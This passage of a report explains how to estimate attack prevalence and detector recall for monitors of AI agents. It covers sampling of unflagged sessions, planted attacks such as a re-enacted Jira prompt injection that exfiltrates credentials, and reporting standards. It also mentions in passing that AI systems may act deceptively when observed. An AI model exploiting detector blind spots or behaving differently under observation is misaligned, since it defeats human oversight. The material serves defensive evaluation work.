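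The 90 confirmed attacks are 0.03% of all sessions. Dividing by a recall of 67% gives an estimated prevalence of 0.045%. The recall is now the weakest part of the estimate because it still comes from a benchmark. Reviewing alerts can't verify it, because missed attacks don't produce alerts, so the 90 caught could be every attack or a tenth of 900.

### Reviewing sessions that nobody flagged

To measure recall in live traffic, analysts have to read some of the sessions that the detector did not flag. In the same example, they choose 3,000 of the 297,000 unflagged sessions at random and find one attack. Each session in the sample represents 99 unflagged ones, so the estimate is 99 missed attacks. Estimated recall is then 90 / (90 + 99), or about 48%, and estimated prevalence is 189 in 300,000, or 0.063%.

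This result depends on a single attack found in 3,000 sessions. At 95% confidence, that finding is compatible with about 3 to 550 missed attacks, so recall could be between about 14% and 97%. Even if the detector missed 99 attacks, a sample of this size would contain none of them about 37% of the time. The analysts might then conclude that the detector misses nothing, although recall could still be as low as about 23%.

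Reading more sessions narrows the interval for recall, but slowly. If the analysts read 30,000 sessions and found ten attacks, the interval would be about 33% to 65%. At two minutes per session, the reading would take 1,000 hours instead of 100.

Analysts can find more attacks in the same time if they read a larger share of the suspicious sessions. They then have to correct for that choice with inverse-probability weights:

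estimated missed attacks = Σᵢ 1 / pᵢ

The sum covers the attacks found in the sample, and pᵢ is the probability that session i was sampled. An attack in a session with a 1 in 10 chance of being sampled counts as ten attacks. Every unflagged session must have some chance of being sampled, because weighting cannot correct for a group that is never sampled.

Suppose a second detector picks out the 10,000 most suspicious of the 297,000 unflagged sessions, and analysts again read 3,000 in total:

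| Unflagged sessions | Number | Read | Weight | Attacks found | Estimated missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Ordinary | 287,000 | 2,000 | 143.5 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 90 missed attacks and a recall of 50%. If the true number of missed attacks is 99, with 90 of them in the suspicious group, the estimate's typical error (standard deviation) is about 46 attacks, compared with about 99 for a simple random sample.

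The improvement from oversampling depends on how many attacks are in the ordinary group. If there were none, the nine attacks found would put recall between about 35% and 69%, compared with 14% to 97% without oversampling. But finding no attacks in 2,000 ordinary sessions is compatible with up to about 430 attacks among all 287,000, and recall could then be about 15%. Oversampling has therefore made very high recall implausible here, but very low recall is still possible. To show that the ordinary group contains fewer than 50 attacks, analysts would have to read about 17,000 of its sessions without finding any.

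The company should preferably choose the suspicious group using something other than the detector's own score, because a detector that doesn't recognise a kind of attack will probably give it a low score, which puts the attack in the ordinary group. In ADR, one obvious group to oversample is the sessions that Tier 1 escalated and Tier 2 then cleared. Uber would also have to sample the sessions that Tier 1 cleared, because ADR caught more of the benchmark's attacks when Li and colleagues removed that tier.

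If analysts recognise only 80% of the missed attacks they read, the estimate of 99 missed attacks should rise to about 124, which lowers recall to about 42%. Wrongly labelling harmless sessions as attacks is a bigger problem. An analyst who mislabels one in 3,000 sessions this way would produce the example's single find even if the detector had missed nothing, so a second analyst should check every find.

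*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by NIST, describes a more general shortage of reliable labels. It cites research which found that labels for live systems are often late, expensive or nonexistent. It also lists privacy as a barrier to monitoring. A random sample of sessions consists almost entirely of innocent people's work, and some companies can't read the sessions at all. Salesforce, for example, can't read its customers' prompts.

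### Planting known attacks

When real attacks are too rare to study, a company can run its own in the live system. Uber did this with its internal security contest and its re-enacted Jira attack, both described earlier. In the contest, ADR connected the logged reasoning with the tool calls and raised an alert for tool misuse. In the Jira attack, it flagged the injected instructions, the access to credentials and the transfer of data to an outside address.

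These exercises show that ADR can follow an attack through several stages in Uber's own environment. Recall can't be calculated from them, because Li and colleagues describe two successes without saying how many attacks Uber planted. To measure recall, a company has to choose the planted attacks in advance and count every one that goes undetected.

Planted attacks test the whole process, including the logging software and the analysts. Suppose testers plant 40 attacks in a system like ADR. The logging software records 38, Tier 1 escalates 34, Tier 2 sends 26 to analysts, and the analysts recognise 24. The process catches 60% of the attacks, and Tier 2 accounts for half of the 16 missed. A benchmark that tested only the two tiers would not detect the four failures in the logging software and among the analysts.

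The test is realistic only if the analysts don't know which alerts come from it. The testers should use fake credentials and a server they control, so that a successful attack does no damage. They also need to record every planted session and remove it from the traffic counts, or the company will overestimate how common attacks are.

Planted attacks can help estimate how often real attacks occur when combined with confirmed alerts. The number planted does not measure that frequency by itself, because the testers chose it. If a detector catches 6 of 30 planted cases of permission abuse, its estimated recall is 20%, so if analysts confirm 8 real cases from its alerts in a month, about 40 probably occurred. But 6 of 30 is compatible with a recall from about 8% to 39%, so the true number could be from about 21 to 104. Allowing for chance in the 8 confirmed cases would widen that range.

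This calculation assumes that real attackers behave much like the testers. Testers who know the detector well may plant harder attacks than most outsiders would attempt, or they may repeat the examples its engineers used. They also cannot plant a kind of attack they haven't thought of, though a random sample of unflagged sessions could contain one.

A company could also plant attacks from its benchmark in the live system. If a detector catches an attack in the benchmark but misses the same attack in the live system, something about the setting probably caused the miss. Engineers can compare the two records to find the cause.

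### What researchers and governments recommend

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for researchers who test detectors on records of agents' work:

1. Report AUROC with prevalence-weighted average precision and the precision at a fixed threshold. Do this for several stated prevalences, such as 1% to 10%, and give margins of error.
2. Say which harmless sessions are behind each precision figure. Give the false-positive rate for each class of harmless session and the recall for each attack pattern.
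3. Report how many of the test's tool calls use tools that were in the training data, and include a test with many new tools.
4. Set thresholds without looking at the test data and report how they perform on every test set. If new tools are likely, hide some tool names during training.
5. Include a simple detector that reads the text, to show how well wording alone separates attacks from harmless sessions. Change the clues that attackers control, such as the length of tool outputs, and see what happens.
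6. When a detector trained on one benchmark is tested on another, also train and test it within the second one. Say how failed attacks count.
7. Test ready-made monitors in the same way, at their standard settings and at a stated prevalence.

Their own results show why margins of error matter. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate, but the 95% interval runs from 20% to 59%, so its alerts could be mostly false or mostly true. The false-positive rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Claude refused to answer 174 times, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag, which is the monitor's default. Without those refusals, the false-positive rate would be 2.8% instead of 3.8%.

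Few researchers follow all this advice. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold, and only one tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it.

The suggested range of 1% to 10% should be extended to include at least 0.1% and 0.01%, because estimates from Uber's figures put credential leaks between those two values as a share of sessions, and other attacks well below that. Developers can apply the precision formula at these lower rates without extra testing, although a small test may not measure the false-positive rate accurately enough for the result to be useful. The list also covers only tests on existing datasets. For live systems, Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts, but they don't describe how to look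 for missed attacks.

Official guidance is more developed for benchmarks than for live systems. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective. NIST has also proposed a statistical method, generalised linear mixed models, that often measures the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques. It demonstrated the method on 22 language models and three general benchmarks, none about security.

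Rao and colleagues collected problems with monitoring deployed AI systems from three workshops and 87 papers, but did not write instructions for doing so. Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against. The only barrier the survey lists specifically for security monitoring is that AI systems may behave deceptively when observed. This is a different problem from estimating how many outside attacks a detector misses.

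Two later documents are also broad. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a four-stage method for organisations designing assessments of real-world impact. The agency accepted comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the three subjects that matter most here: adversarial testing, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results.

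### Are base rates too uncertain to use?

Developers can report results for a range of prevalences even though nobody knows the realistic values. Precision figures from a benchmark are already based on an assumed prevalence, the benchmark's own. ADR's precision of 100%, for example, is based on 13.9% of sessions being malicious, a value few companies would choose. If developers state a range, readers can at least see the assumption and replace it.

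A stronger objection is that attack rates change. One poisoned document can hijack thirty sessions in a day, after a month without any attacks. The margins of error given above assume that sessions are independent, so they are too narrow when many attacks come from one source. An estimate from a quiet month is also a poor guide to the attack rate during the next campaign. Companies should therefore consider attack rates well above any they have recorded when they decide how many alerts they could handle.

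Repeating the measurements helps separate changes in attacks from changes in the detector. If analysts confirm 90 attacks one month and 180 the next, attackers may have become more active or the detector may have improved. Testers who plant the same set of attacks each month can check whether recall has changed, as long as the engineers don't tune the detector to that set. Rao and colleagues list how often to measure as an open question.

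Companies that object to publishing the figures for confidentiality reasons can still measure them. Workshop participants said that companies have few incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A company can reveal less by publishing rates per 10,000 sessions, which don't show how many sessions it runs. Recall for each technique is more sensitive because attackers could use it to find techniques that are likely to work. A developer could share those results privately with customers and publish only overall figures, but outside researchers then couldn't recalculate the overall figures for a different mix of attacks.

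### A model report for one detector

The report below describes an imaginary detector with the same benchmark results as ADR. The live-traffic figures come from the worked example that uses a simple random sample of unflagged sessions, and they don't describe Uber. The 95% confidence limits are in brackets.

| Measure | ADR-Bench | Live traffic in one month |
|---|---|---|
| Items examined | 302 tasks | 300,000 sessions |
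| Items flagged | 28 | 3,000 |
| Attacks | 42, chosen by the designers | About 189 (93 to 640) |
| Attack prevalence | 13.9% | 0.063% (0.03% to 0.21%) |
| Recall | 67% (52% to 79%) | 48% (14% to 97%) |
| False-positive rate | 0% (up to 1.15%) | 0.97% |
| Precision | 100% | 3% |
| How the attacks were identified | Labels set in advance | Review of all alerts and 3,000 unflagged sessions |

The live column should also divide the 2,910 harmless alerts into classes such as authorised tests and detector errors.

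A second table gives the results by kind of attack, with a row for each of the five tactics. Rows for each of the 17 techniques would be better, but Li and colleagues publish ADR's results only by tactic. The numbers of planted attacks and confirmed cases are again invented. The last column is the number of confirmed cases divided by the share of planted attacks that the detector caught.

| Tactic | Caught on ADR-Bench | Planted attacks caught | Confirmed in traffic | Estimated in traffic |
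|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | 13 of 19 (43% to 87%) | 21 of 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Permission abuse | 1 of 5 (1% to 72%) | 6 of 30 | 8 | 40 |
| Security control bypass | 5 of 5 (48% to 100%) | 26 of 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning and data manipulation | 5 of 9 (21% to 86%) | 15 of 30 | 9 | 18 |
| Operational impact | 4 of 4 (40% to 100%) | 27 of 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 28 of 42 | 95 of 150 | 90 | 161 |

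Permission abuse makes up 9% of the confirmed attacks but 25% of the estimated ones, so a team that looked only at its alerts would underestimate its share. The estimated total of 161 attacks is fairly close to the 189 estimated from the random sample, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure because the sample is compatible with anything from 93 to 640 attacks.

Uber's published results would fill the ADR-Bench column. For live traffic, they give a precision of 34% or 51%, depending on whether authorised tests count as correct alerts. To complete the report, Uber would have to add the exact numbers of sessions and alerts, the results of its planted attacks, and a review of sessions that ADR didn't flag.
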